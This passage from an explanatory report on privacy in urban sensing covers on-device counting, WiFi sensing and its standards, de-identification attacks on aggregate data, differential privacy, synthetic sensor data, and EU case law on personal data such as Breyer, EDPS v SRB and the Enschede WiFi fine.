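When a camera counts people itself and sends only the total, no one else gets a record of an individual that could be linked to other records, unless the total is one. Most of the evidence that operators do this comes from their own policies, and Chicago's policy let researchers keep some images. Someone who can physically reach a device may also be able to copy whatever it stores, as hackers did with a Flock camera.

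The main weakness is that software decides what the device does. A counting camera still takes in full images. Its software finds the people in each one, updates the total and deletes the image. A software update could make the camera calculate an embedding for each person before deleting the image and send it with the total. The camera would look the same and its counts would still be right. The supplier might not need to train a new model, because models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on data with all the people removed could still tell people apart.

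The extra traffic from sending an embedding of each passer-by would be easy to miss. An embedding of 128 numbers, the length DeepSORT uses, takes 128 bytes at one byte per number. For 10,000 passers-by a day, that is about 1.3 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

A physical limit on what the device can send would protect people better than a promise about its software. Sending a one-byte count every minute takes 1,440 bytes a day. If the device's radio link could carry no more than that, a camera with updated software could send at most 11 embeddings a day, though it could still store the rest for somebody to collect. Operators could instead put the software in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then nobody could fix a security flaw. Publishing every version of the software would let outsiders check for new functions, if they could also confirm which version a camera was running.

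### Deleting records and changing identifiers

Short retention limits how much someone can learn about a person's past movements by linking a name to a track. People can still use the data before it is deleted, and San Diego detectives used data kept for only five days in more than 200 investigations. An operator can make deletion more reliable by giving the device a small memory that each new recording overwrites, so that keeping more data would require new hardware.

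Deletion also has to cover everything made from the recordings. A network trained to recognise 100 regular visitors can still recognise them after the operator has erased every recording it learned from. A city's deletion rule has no effect on copies that the police or a contractor have already saved.

Daily identifiers are meant to stop anyone from linking a device's records from one day to the next. The operator of a sensor that logs the hardware addresses of passing devices might replace each address with a *hash*, a code that is easy to calculate from the address but can't be calculated backwards. Hashing alone is weak because there are only 2⁴⁸ possible addresses, about 281 trillion, and a machine that calculates ten billion hashes a second could try them all in under eight hours. Adding a secret random number to each address before hashing prevents this. If the operator deletes the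 number every midnight and picks a new one, the same phone gets an unrelated code the next day, and nobody can recalculate yesterday's. An operator who keeps the old numbers can undo the protection at any time.

Most people in the Nagoya phone data had a unique pair of home and work locations, so an analyst could still link many daily tracks by where they start and finish, even if the identifiers change each day. Daily identifiers probably protect people better with street sensors than with phones, since few street sensors cover both a person's home and their workplace.

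Cameras and lidar have no address to scramble, so with them the operator has to delete the embeddings instead.

### Leaving out the hardware

A software update can't make a device record what its hardware can't measure. Two infrared beams across a doorway can count people entering and leaving, but no software could make them recognise faces. A noise monitor could contain a simple circuit that averages loudness before the signal reaches any processor, so that the device never holds speech in digital form.

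Beam sensors count two people walking side by side as one and can't pick out a wheelchair user who needs longer to cross. They also record when each crossing happens, so a single crossing at three in the morning is easy to match with the badge that opened the door.

Chicago's designers left out the Bluetooth modem but kept the cameras and microphones. The parts that remain in a device may have uses the buyer didn't expect. Xu and colleagues made a simple sonar from a loudspeaker and microphones, and any device with a WiFi radio may be able to sense people around it.

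### Fewer or noisier WiFi reports

A café that turns off its WiFi to avoid sensing its customers also takes away a service they came for, so engineers have looked for ways to keep the network running while making its signals harder to use for sensing.

The simplest measure is to have the router request beamforming feedback less often. Todt and colleagues tested this in the BFId study by removing more and more reports from each recorded walk and retraining the model each time. Accuracy fell only slightly. Each walk originally had about 40 reports of 740 numbers each, so even four reports hold nearly 3,000 numbers. Ordinary networks may well send reports less often than the tuned network in the experiment, but this test suggests that the lower rate would not protect anyone.

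The test covers only recognition within a visit, though. Across visits, WiFi recognition barely worked even with all the reports.

Another method adds random noise to the fixed pattern at the start of each WiFi packet, so that a receiver measures a distorted version of the room. The transmitter can add the noise itself, but this protects people only if nobody hostile controls it. A panel on the wall can instead pick up the signal and repeat it with noise. Todt and colleagues report that both versions made sensing much less accurate in earlier studies, most of which tried to locate people. But researchers have built them only with laboratory radios and expect them to slow the network. It is also unclear whether the noise would survive the compression that turns a channel measurement into feedback.

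A phone could instead add the noise to its own feedback. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (Seif and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomising the angles a device sends by enough to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. An earlier method of randomising the angles worked only with simple antenna arrangements and gave no such guarantee. Seif and colleagues report strong privacy with little loss of signal quality, but their evidence comes from numerical simulations. The next step would be to record people walking past devices that use the method and retrain a recogniser on those recordings, as Hanisch and colleagues did with blurred faces.

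### Encrypted reports and the new WiFi standards

Encrypting the feedback would stop outsiders from reading it and would not make it less accurate. In 2025, Todt and colleagues thought this would require a change to the WiFi standard and might leave some devices incompatible. The IEEE, an engineering association, has since published two relevant amendments to the standard, according to its 802.11 working group. 802.11bf, on sensing, was published in September 2025, and 802.11bi, on privacy, on 23 October 2026.

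The sensing amendment makes sensing, which researchers had done with modified equipment, a standard function of WiFi. According to IEEE (2025), it covers frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz, which include the usual WiFi bands, and those above 45 GHz. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) listed security and privacy among the features the amendment's drafters were considering. Todt and colleagues nevertheless said the amendment had no privacy protections, and urged the working group to add some or abandon beamforming.

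In an April 2022 exchange on an IEEE 802.11 mailing list, one of the drafters described sensing reports as travelling in protected messages between two devices. That would keep a neighbour from reading the measurements, but the network's owner could still analyse the movements of anyone walking through the room, including people who carry no device. So the criticism probably stands even if the final text includes this protection.

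The privacy amendment deals with the feedback reports. It aims to protect information such as people's location, movements, contacts and activities, according to the *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BI (EPP) Meeting Update*. *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025) lists encryption of beamforming reports among the features the amendment introduces, and a draft discussed in March 2025 had protected versions of the report formats used in WiFi 6 and WiFi 7 (IEEE 802.11, 2025). The requirement behind this work, quoted in *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), made the protection optional and applied it only between a router and a device that has joined its network, when both support the new features.

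If the published amendment follows these drafts, it fixes the weakness that made BFId so easy to carry out, but only for equipment that uses the option. Routers and phones already in use would need at least new software. In January 2026, *Path to Diversity* (2026) still described the reports as unencrypted and open to attackers trying to detect occupants or infer what someone is typing.

Encrypting the reports does not stop a café from tracking its own customers, because the router's owner can decrypt them. An outsider can still sense people by measuring channel state information from the fixed pattern at the start of each packet, which has to stay readable for WiFi to work. This takes rarer equipment in a better position, so encryption makes spying on someone else's network harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

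### Notices and live displays

Requiring notice can make an operator less willing to use sensors, since a city that has to announce them may face the kind of opposition that ended San Diego's cameras. Notice also gives people a chance to protect themselves, but it does not change what a sensor can do.

Todt, Kablo and colleagues tested how much people learn from encountering sensors in person. In November 2024, 172 people in Karlsruhe walked through a model station turnstile fitted with a video camera, a thermal camera, a depth camera, lidar, radar and WiFi. The researchers pointed out every sensor by name. Half of the participants also saw live displays of what each one recorded, except for WiFi, whose data doesn't form a picture. Everyone answered questions before and afterwards about what each sensor could reveal.

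Beforehand, most participants knew that video cameras can identify people, but few thought that radar or lidar could. About 71% believed that WiFi could reveal identity, but many of them were thinking of the data they hand over when they log on to a public network. Some weren't worried because they could choose not to connect, but WiFi sensing also works on people who never connect and have no phone with them.

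The displays corrected some of these beliefs. People who saw the thermal images became more likely to think that the camera could identify them, and their average concern rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. But people who saw the radar images, which are scatters of coloured points, became less likely to believe that radar could reveal gender or age, although earlier studies have inferred both from it. Their concern about radar fell from 1.65 to 1.33, while it hardly changed among people who had only walked past the sensors. The share who didn't know how concerned to be about radar also fell, from 12% to 2%.

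Participants who became less worried about radar were partly right, because in the MultiGait tests it recognised people poorly on a different visit. But they judged it by how the raw data looked, and owners make the same mistake when they call a sensor private. A live display shows the data before a model has processed it. Todt, Kablo and colleagues recommend that public information describe everything a sensor's data can reveal, though they did not test a notice that does so. They also suggest that regulators check claims that a sensor is privacy-friendly.

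The participants were 23 years old on average, and 78% had a background in information technology, so the general public may well understand these sensors less. The paper takes its title from a participant who was not worried about video because the city would look at it only after a crime or something similar. San Diego's residents had received a similar assurance.

### Spot audits of AI cameras

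*Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a check that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed for operators who already have powerful cameras. Under the proposal, a city runs its own AI on its camera footage, and an independent body, the Recorder, controls the firewall around the system. Before any result leaves the system, the operator has to declare which cameras it came from, what period it covers and what it is for. The Recorder compares the declaration with the legal rules and enters its decision in a log that is hard to alter. The Recorder has no decryption keys, so it never sees the footage or the results.

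The Recorder therefore can't detect a lie. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and then use the result for something else. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing a sample of declarations with what the operator actually released. Logs like Flock's would not be enough for these audits because they leave out the results.

How well the audits deter misuse depends on how often they happen and how heavy the penalties are. If auditors check a share *p* of releases and the penalty is *S*, then misuse worth *B* to the operator is no longer worthwhile when *p* × *S* is greater than *B*. With checks on 1% of releases, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. Repeated misuse is easier to catch. Random checks on 5% of releases would find a single false declaration one time in 20, but would find at least one of 50 false declarations about 92% of the time.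 Such checks would probably catch an officer who looks up a former partner every day for two months.

Fujii told Zorz that no single audit rate or penalty suits every case and that cities should adjust both with experience. The scheme also has problems that audits can't fix. Someone who gets around the firewall leaves no record, and the operators might come to control the Recorder. If a city's rules are discriminatory, the system will enforce them.

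In a 2024 paper summarised in Gunma University's *Regulation of AI output*, Fujii argued that street cameras covering every point in a public area could help to find abducted children and confused elderly people. Fujii suggested keeping the cost down by fitting the cameras when a city replaces its streetlights, which is how San Diego got its cameras.

No city has yet run the full system. In an earlier trial, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, but Fujii's own standard for acceptance also requires that people give a reason, such as a benefit or the absence of harm, and that they have not changed their routes, what they say or whether they attend gatherings. The trial did not measure whether anyone had started to avoid the street.

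## Publishing counts and sensor data without exposing individuals

A city whose sensors count people on the device keeps only totals, which it will usually want to publish because planners, shops and researchers use footfall figures. These totals can still reveal information about individuals, even though no row describes a person. The methods for preventing this vary a lot in how well they protect people and how much they reduce the data's usefulness.

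### Small counts and differences

A count of one can reveal an individual's movements. If a footpath counter records one passage between three and four in the morning, anyone who knows that a particular man was out at that hour can guess which way he went. A count of zero would show that he didn't go that way.

Large totals can reveal information about individuals when they overlap. Suppose an office publishes the number of people in the whole building and, on another page, the number on every floor except the fifth. If those figures are 212 and 209 at eight in the evening, three people are on the fifth floor. The same subtraction works over time, when a total rises by one just as someone walks through the door. *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering* (2025), a study of data shared between computers, rebuilds individual records from the changes between successive sums over the same people.

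### Rebuilding paths from totals

Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, went further and recovered individuals' movements over a week or more using only the number of people at each phone mast in each half hour. They computed these counts from records of 100,000 customers of a Chinese phone operator and about 15,500 users of a mobile app.

Everyone in such a table is in exactly one place in each half hour. A total of 40 at one mast is therefore the same as 40 separate locations with the names removed, and the attacker has to link each location to the right one in the next half hour. The program predicts where each track will go next, measures how far each candidate location lies from the prediction, and picks the set of links with the smallest total distance. It predicts differently at different times:

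1. **At night**, it assumes that people stay where they are.
2. **During the day**, it assumes that they keep the same speed and direction, so the next position is the current one plus the last step.
3. **From one day to the next**, it joins the daily tracks that divide their time among the same masts in similar proportions.

The recovered tracks gave the correct location for 91% of the half-hour intervals in the app data and 73% in the operator's data. More than 95% of the tracks could also be distinguished from all the others by their two most visited places, which are usually home and work.

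Making the operator's data coarser did not stop the recovery. Replacing mast sectors with whole districts raised accuracy from 73% to 89%, probably because movement between large areas is easier to predict. But it made the tracks less distinctive, and the share with a unique combination of top two places fell to 62%. Using three-hour slots instead of half hours also raised accuracy, without making the tracks less distinctive.

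These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. App users spent 76% of their time at one mast, so guessing that mast every time would have been about 76% right. The operator's customers spent 36% of their time at one mast, so the 73% result for them is more impressive. On average, at least a fifth of the half-hour records were also missing, and the team filled the gaps by placing people on a straight line between known positions. A program that predicts straight-line movement will do well on those points.

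D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues could not get the commercial data for *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024), so they rewrote the program and ran it on public records of a few dozen people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto. The original method reached 41% accuracy at best. Their improved version, which uses people's past movements, reached 54% in Beijing and 32% for the taxis. They conclude that the 2017 figures probably overstate what an attacker could do in practice. They attribute part of the gap to their small datasets, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the 2017 study found that recovery gets easier with fewer people and reached 99% with 1,000.

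The attack also needs every total to cover the same people. Street counters don't meet this condition because pedestrians come and go. A care home with a sensor in every room comes much closer, and the night-time rule would work well there because most residents start the day in their own beds.

### Testing whether one person is in a total

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person was counted in a total. That matters when belonging to the group is sensitive, as with the passengers on a clinic's shuttle bus. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) was the first formal study of this kind of attack on location data, but the strongest version of the attack needed real location records of many other people from the same area.

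Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, removed that requirement. Their attacker knows only some of the target's movements and uses the published totals to estimate how busy each place and hour is. The attacker then invents thousands of people whose movements fit those estimates and builds practice totals from them, half with the target included. A classifier then learns from these to tell whether the target is included.

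The researchers tested this on totals for 1,000 people, including a month of phone records divided into about 500 areas and 720 hours. They measured how often the classifier rated a total that included the target above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. It scored at least 0.99. One person barely changes any single figure, but the attacker can combine these small changes across hundreds of thousands of figures.

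### Minimum-count thresholds

The usual defence is to publish a count only if it reaches a minimum. Carvalho and colleagues, for example, removed risky data points from Porto's WiFi logs, following an earlier proposal to drop periods with fewer than ten devices. A threshold is easy to explain and hides someone walking alone at 3 a.m.

Publishing only counts above a threshold fails against someone who can add to the count. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, sketch such an attack on published counts of Wikipedia readers by country. The attacker has bots view an obscure page just often enough to reach the threshold in every country, then emails the target a link to it. When the target opens the link, the page appears in the data only for the country where the target lives. Similarly, if a counter on a quiet lane has a threshold of ten,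 an attacker could walk past it ten times in an hour and learn from whether a figure is published for that hour if anyone else came by.

Thresholds don't prevent subtraction either, since counts of 212 and 209 would both be published. A threshold high enough to work may also leave little to publish. When Guan and colleagues hid every count of five or less, their attack did little better than guessing, but this removed 99% of the non-zero figures. When they hid only counts of one, the attack still scored above 0.9.

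### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what the public sees. A publishing method *M*, which includes some randomness, satisfies it with parameter ε if

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

for every set *S* of possible results and every two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a man had walked past could be at most 73% sure after seeing the figures. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52%.

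The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows, so they can't defeat it by padding the count or subtracting one total from another. But publishing more figures about the same person weakens it, because the figures' ε values add up.

The standard way to satisfy the definition for a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|/Δ). The *sensitivity*, Δ, is the largest total change one record can make to the published figures. Shifting the distribution by Δ changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε, the maximum the definition allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε.

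If ε = 1 and one person can change only one hourly count, and only by one, then Δ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. For a junction with 150 pedestrians an hour, the city might publish 149 or 152, which is accurate enough for planning. But if one person can appear in all 24 hourly counts at ten sensors, Δ is 240 and the standard deviation is about 339. The published figure for the same junction could then easily be 500, or below zero.

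| What the noise protects | Δ | Standard deviation at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One appearance in one hourly count | 1 | 1.4 |
| Five appearances | 5 | 7.1 |
| A whole day at ten sensors | 240 | 339 |

The guarantee has to cover the most extreme person possible, someone who passes ten sensors every hour for a day, even though nobody really does. Publishing totals over longer periods makes the noise smaller relative to the count. A standard deviation of 339 is more than twice an hourly count of 150 but less than a tenth of a daily total of 3,600.

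Noise from the normal distribution also helps, because it needs to grow only with the square root of the number of counts a person can affect. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) uses it for page views by country. The privacy setting there is slightly stricter than ε = 1 with a one-in-ten-million allowance for results that break the limit. For the 240 hourly counts, that setting would require noise with a standard deviation of about 89, which is still far too much at the junction but fine at a station with 3,000 people an hour.

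### Capping people without recognising them

Most organisations that use differential privacy limit how many records each person can contribute, which keeps Δ small. A phone company can do this by keeping at most 20 records per customer per day. A pedestrian counter can't do it without being able to recognise people, because to ignore someone's sixth passage it would have to link that passage to the previous five.

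The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had the same problem because it chooses not to track its readers. It solved this by having each reader's device do the capping. The device marks the first ten different pages of the day and sends only a yes or no with each page view, so the server never learns which views belong together. This let the foundation raise the median number of figures it released per day from 9,000, under rounding and a threshold of 1,000, to 360,000. Some analysts whom Triedman and colleagues interviewed wrongly assumed that such useful data must be less private.

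Pedestrians carry no device that could mark their appearances for a camera. Adeleye and colleagues faced the same problem with older page-view records, which no device had marked. They protected a fixed number of page views a day, 30 or 300 depending on the period, and accepted weaker protection for anyone who viewed more. A sensor operator could do the same with appearances. With ε set to 1, a city that protected five appearances a day would add noise with a standard deviation of about seven to its counts. A courier who passed the sensors 40 times in a day would have weaker protection, with an effective ε of 8.

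*Privid* (2021), a system for analysing public video, bases its protection on time in view instead. It protects people whose appearances stay within a length and number set by the video's owner. Privid cuts the video into short pieces, analyses each separately, and caps how much each piece can add to the result. If the owner allows for two appearances of up to 30 seconds, and uses five-second pieces that can each add up to ten, an appearance touches at most seven pieces. One person can therefore change the total by up to 140, and the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 198. *Privid* reported accuracy of 79% to 99% compared with the same analysis without noise.

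The owner doesn't need to find every person in the video to choose these limits. On one city street, the detection software missed 76% of the people but estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds when it was actually 270, so it erred on the safe side. The limit on how many times a person appears is harder to set. Someone who passes twice a day appears 14 times in a week, so a limit of two appearances protects their presence that week at 7ε rather than ε, which is weaker.

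A city that can't limit how many times each person is counted must choose between protecting a single appearance and protecting a person's whole day. Protecting single appearances keeps the figures accurate and hides whether a man crossed at 8:14 on Tuesday, but a pattern he repeats every day may still show. In tests by Guan and colleagues, their attack still scored above 0.9 when single visits were protected with ε = 1. Protecting whole days with ε of 1 or less cut the score to below 0.55, and they recommend that level or a stricter one. They could cap each person's daily visits because they used phone and Twitter records.

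The gap is smaller for a single isolated sensor. Most people pass it twice a day, and noise with a standard deviation of only 2.8 covers both appearances. The difficulty comes from networks, where one person can contribute to many counts.

A claim that data is "differentially private" therefore means little without ε and the unit it protects. Google used ε = 0.66 for each published figure in its pandemic mobility data, according to *Interplay between intra-urban population density and mobility* (2021), so someone who appears in many figures has weaker protection overall. Apple uses values from 2 to 16 per person per day, according to Guan and colleagues. At 16, the guarantee is very weak, because the formula allows a result to be nearly nine million times as likely with a person's data as without it. The US standards agency published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*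 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) partly because software vendors may promise that nobody can ever be re-identified.

### Replacing a sensor stream with a generated one

Some services need a continuous stream of readings, not totals. An energy manager may want minute-by-minute temperature and carbon dioxide readings from an office whose staff don't want to reveal when they are on calls. Gao and colleagues built a system called PrivateHub after finding that air monitors could reveal office activities. It sends such a service artificial readings and keeps the real ones on the owner's computer.

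Gao and colleagues generate synthetic sensor readings with a *diffusion model*, a network trained on real recordings with noise added so that it can turn random noise into realistic data. They first train the model to produce readings for each kind of activity. The owner then lists the activities to hide, and a second round of training moves the model's output closer to real recordings of ordinary activities and further from generated examples of the private ones. A separate classifier measures this closeness and discards poor samples.

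The table shows how often a classifier trained on the data recognised each activity. Home datasets are labelled with the city names used in the original collection.

| Data | Ordinary activities: real, generated | Private activity: real, generated |
|---|---|---|
| Office air monitors | 95%, 95% | Video calls: 93%, 40% |
| Home sensors, Milan | 84%, 84% | Bathing: 78%, 38% |
| Home sensors, Kyoto 3 | 84%, 73% | Bathing: 70%, 24% |
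| Phones and watches | 79%, 78% | Showering: 76%, 36% |

Simpler methods did worse on the Milan data. Replacing private periods with recordings of ordinary ones hid them better, at about 25%, but recognition of ordinary activities fell to 62%. Adding enough noise to match PrivateHub's privacy reduced that recognition to 64%.

PrivateHub's trade-off is good but has a downside, as the Kyoto home shows. Attackers can also still detect the private activities more often than by guessing, which would be right 25% of the time in the office and about 9% in the homes. An attacker who knew that the Milan data was artificial and retrained on it raised detection from 39% to 45%. Unlike differential privacy, these results against particular attackers set no limit on what a better attacker could learn.

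Ordinary activities also stay visible by design, so the stream from an office with one regular user would probably still show when that person was there.

Generated movement data could also expose the people whose journeys were used to train the model. *M-STAR* (2025) describes a model that generates artificial daily journeys. A test of whether particular real journeys were in its training data was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) warns that models trained to predict people's movements can memorise and leak individuals' data, so a model's owner should run such tests before sharing it or its output.

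Generators can also come with a mathematical privacy guarantee. In *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), each person's device adds noise to its reports and sends them without an identifier. The server uses the noisy reports to estimate overall traffic patterns, then generates artificial journeys that follow those patterns. Like Wikimedia's cap, this protects people only when the data comes from their own devices, so it doesn't protect someone walking past a lidar unit.

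## European rules on identifiable people and biometrics

In the European Union, a city has to justify, limit and explain its use of sensor data only if the data is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines this as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This clearly includes video of a face, but usually not an hourly count of passers-by. Much of the data a smart junction keeps is harder to classify, such as rows of positions, hashed phone addresses and embeddings, which don't include names.

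### Means reasonably likely to be used

Information is personal data if it relates to somebody and that person is identifiable. The first condition is easy to meet. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The content of a data row that gives a pedestrian's position and speed links it to that pedestrian. The Dutch lawyer and law professor Zwenne adds in the lecture *Het begrip «persoonsgegevens» en het belang van Enschede* (2024) that factually wrong information counts too. A track that mixes up two people can therefore still be personal data.

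Whether the person is identifiable is harder to decide. Under the GDPR's preamble, courts and regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, either by the holder of the data or by anybody else. They must look at objective factors such as cost, time, and current and developing technology. The answer for the same data can therefore change over time. Unnamed location tracks that were hardly worth tracing to a person in 2018 are easier to trace now that AI agents can identify the people behind some of them for a few dollars each.

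The preamble gives *singling out* as an example of a means of identifying someone, but lawyers disagree about whether singling someone out is enough to identify them. On the wider reading, a system identifies people once it can tell them apart from others and treat them differently, even if it has no names. The shop that sends a guard to the door when a visitor's embedding matches its list would then be handling personal data. On the narrower reading, singling out is only a step towards finding out who someone is. Zwenne takes the narrower view and notes that the Dutch government told parliament in 2013 that it saw no support for including singling out in the definition.

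The wording slightly favours the narrower reading, because it treats singling out as a means of identifying a person, not as identification itself. But the wider reading covers the harms better, since someone can turn a person away at a door without knowing their name. The Court of Justice has been able to leave the question largely open, because in its main cases someone could supply the person's name.

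### Breyer and EDPS v SRB

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to stop the federal government's websites from storing visitors' IP addresses. The websites recorded only a temporary IP address and the time of the visit, but the visitor's internet provider knew whose connection it was. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that such an address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information. German operators seemed to have such means, because after a cyberattack they could go to the authorities, who could get the visitor's name from the provider.

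The Court also held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used to identify someone if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Excluding illegal means makes sense for a company that obeys the law, but it works less well for insiders who misuse their access. San Diego's police allegedly used plate readers to follow a colleague's partner, and a rule against doing so would not have made it impossible.

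Later cases applied the test to other codes. In 2023 the Court held that a vehicle's identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to the person on the registration certificate. In 2024 it held that a string of characters storing a web user's advertising preferences was personal data, partly because the industry body IAB Europe could require its members to provide the information that would identify users. A Belgian court then followed that ruling, according to the Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*. The same reasoning should apply to a city whose contract entitles it to its supplier's video, because the city has a means of identifying people even if it has never asked for the recordings.

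The most important recent ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on the process. It replaced their names with random codes that only the Board could link to a person, then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

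A lower court annulled that decision in 2023 because the Supervisor had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside but accepted part of the lower court's reasoning. Replacing names with codes, which lawyers call *pseudonymisation*, can mean that data is no longer personal for a recipient who can neither undo the coding nor identify people by cross-checking the data with other information.

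The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte. The duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether the collector can identify the people at that moment. The Court also repeated that if a holder passes data to someone who can reasonably identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder.

### One junction, several holders

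Under these rulings, the legal status of the same minute of data from the junction with a camera, lidar, WiFi and a noise monitor can depend on who holds it. The table applies the test to some likely holders, though a court would want more facts about each.

| Holder | What it has | Personal data for this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| City traffic department | Video, and rows of positions from the same minute | Yes, because the video shows who each row describes |
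| University | The rows only, with track numbers that soon expire | Probably not, if it cannot obtain the video or match the rows to other records |
| Police investigating a collision | The rows, witness statements and number plates | Yes |
| Café with a login page | WiFi connection logs and customers' email addresses | Yes |
| Newspaper reader | An hourly total of 150 pedestrians | No |

The university's position is the least secure, because a row that shows a wheelchair user leaving a particular house at 7:40 may identify that person to anyone who knows the street. A contract that forbids the university from trying to name people would help, since only legal means of identification count. Removing the first and last few metres of each track would also help. Even then, the city must treat the transfer as a disclosure of personal data and tell people about it, because the rows are personal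 data when the city holds them.

After deleting the video, the city may be unable to name anyone in last month's rows. But the rows were personal data when the city collected them, so its data protection duties applied then. It can stop treating them as personal data only if it can also rule out other ways of naming people, including through records that the police or a neighbouring business could combine with the rows.

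### The Enschede WiFi sensors

The longest legal dispute over this test in ambient sensing concerned Enschede, a Dutch city of about 160,000 people. To measure how busy its centre was, the city used sensors that picked up the hardware addresses of phones with WiFi switched on. The system hashed the addresses and shortened the resulting codes. The period at issue ran from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, to 21 April 2020, according to *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm BarentsKrans.

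Shortening a code can protect people because several phones may end up sharing one, but the protection depends on how many codes remain possible. With a million possible codes and 10,000 phones, only about one phone in a hundred would share its code with another, so the rest could still be followed individually.

In March 2021 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the city €600,000 for processing phone owners' data without a legal basis (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2021). This was apparently its first GDPR fine against a public body. A city spokesperson told Wray (2021), "We do not follow, we only count." The regulator accepted that the city had not meant to track anyone and found no sign that it had, but objected that the system made tracking possible.

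To show that the data was personal, the regulator had to explain how someone could identify a phone's owner. In its decision, which Zwenne quotes, it argued that the supplier's staff could do this because they knew where each sensor was and had access to its memory and software. When a sensor detected a new device, an employee could look, in person or through a camera, to see who had just walked into range. At a quiet moment there might be only one person, and the employee could confirm the match by asking for their phone's address.

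The city lost its objection before the regulator and went to court. On 2 February 2024 the Overijssel district court annulled the fine. It found that the regulator had repeatedly relied on what was plausible instead of investigating the facts. The court held that a theoretical possibility of identification was not enough, and that the regulator had not tested whether an employee could identify a phone user by sight or considered the cost and time involved.

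The regulator appealed to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such cases. In July 2026 the Council upheld the district court's ruling, so the city does not have to pay, according to Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026).

Computable reported that PFM, the sensors' supplier, took the 2024 judgment as confirmation that its product met strict privacy standards. The judgment did not go that far, because it rested on what the regulator had failed to prove. Another regulator with better evidence might win against a similar system. Hardware addresses can also still be personal data, as the Dutch government agreed in 2026 when answering a question about a telecoms company in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Such a company can often look up the customer behind an address.

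The regulator also chose a weak example. Few supplier employees have a reason to stand in a shopping street at dawn and match faces to codes. A card terminal or badge reader near a sensor would have supplied names and times automatically. The regulator could have obtained the kind of evidence the court wanted by taking one sensor, asking for the records of the shop next to it and counting how many codes it could match to names.

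It is fair to require that evidence when a fine of €600,000 is at stake, since the regulator is the one alleging an offence. The drawback is that the operator, which knows its own system best, may benefit if neither it nor anyone else investigates whether people are identifiable.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR a test under which whether information is personal depends on who holds it. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify them.

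The Commission said that its proposal took account of *EDPS v SRB*. The first part resembles the ruling, but the second is hard to reconcile with the Court's warning that data can indirectly become personal for a holder who passes it to someone able to name people. Suppose a contractor at the junction holds only unnamed rows and sells them to a data broker with phone records and an AI agent. Under the current rules, the contractor shares responsibility for protecting the people in the data. Under the proposal, it could argue that the GDPR didn't apply to it and that only the broker had duties towards them.

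The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor broadly supported the package but opposed this change. They argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't. The digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* raised the practical objection that data usually passes through many companies, and one dataset could be personal for some of them and not for others. This is already partly true after *EDPS v SRB*, so the objection is a stronger argument against extending the approach than against the approach itself.

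Supporters also have a reasonable case. A researcher who receives coded data and cannot decode it can do little for the people in it, and could not find a particular person's record if asked. Applying every GDPR duty to that researcher costs money and may protect nobody.

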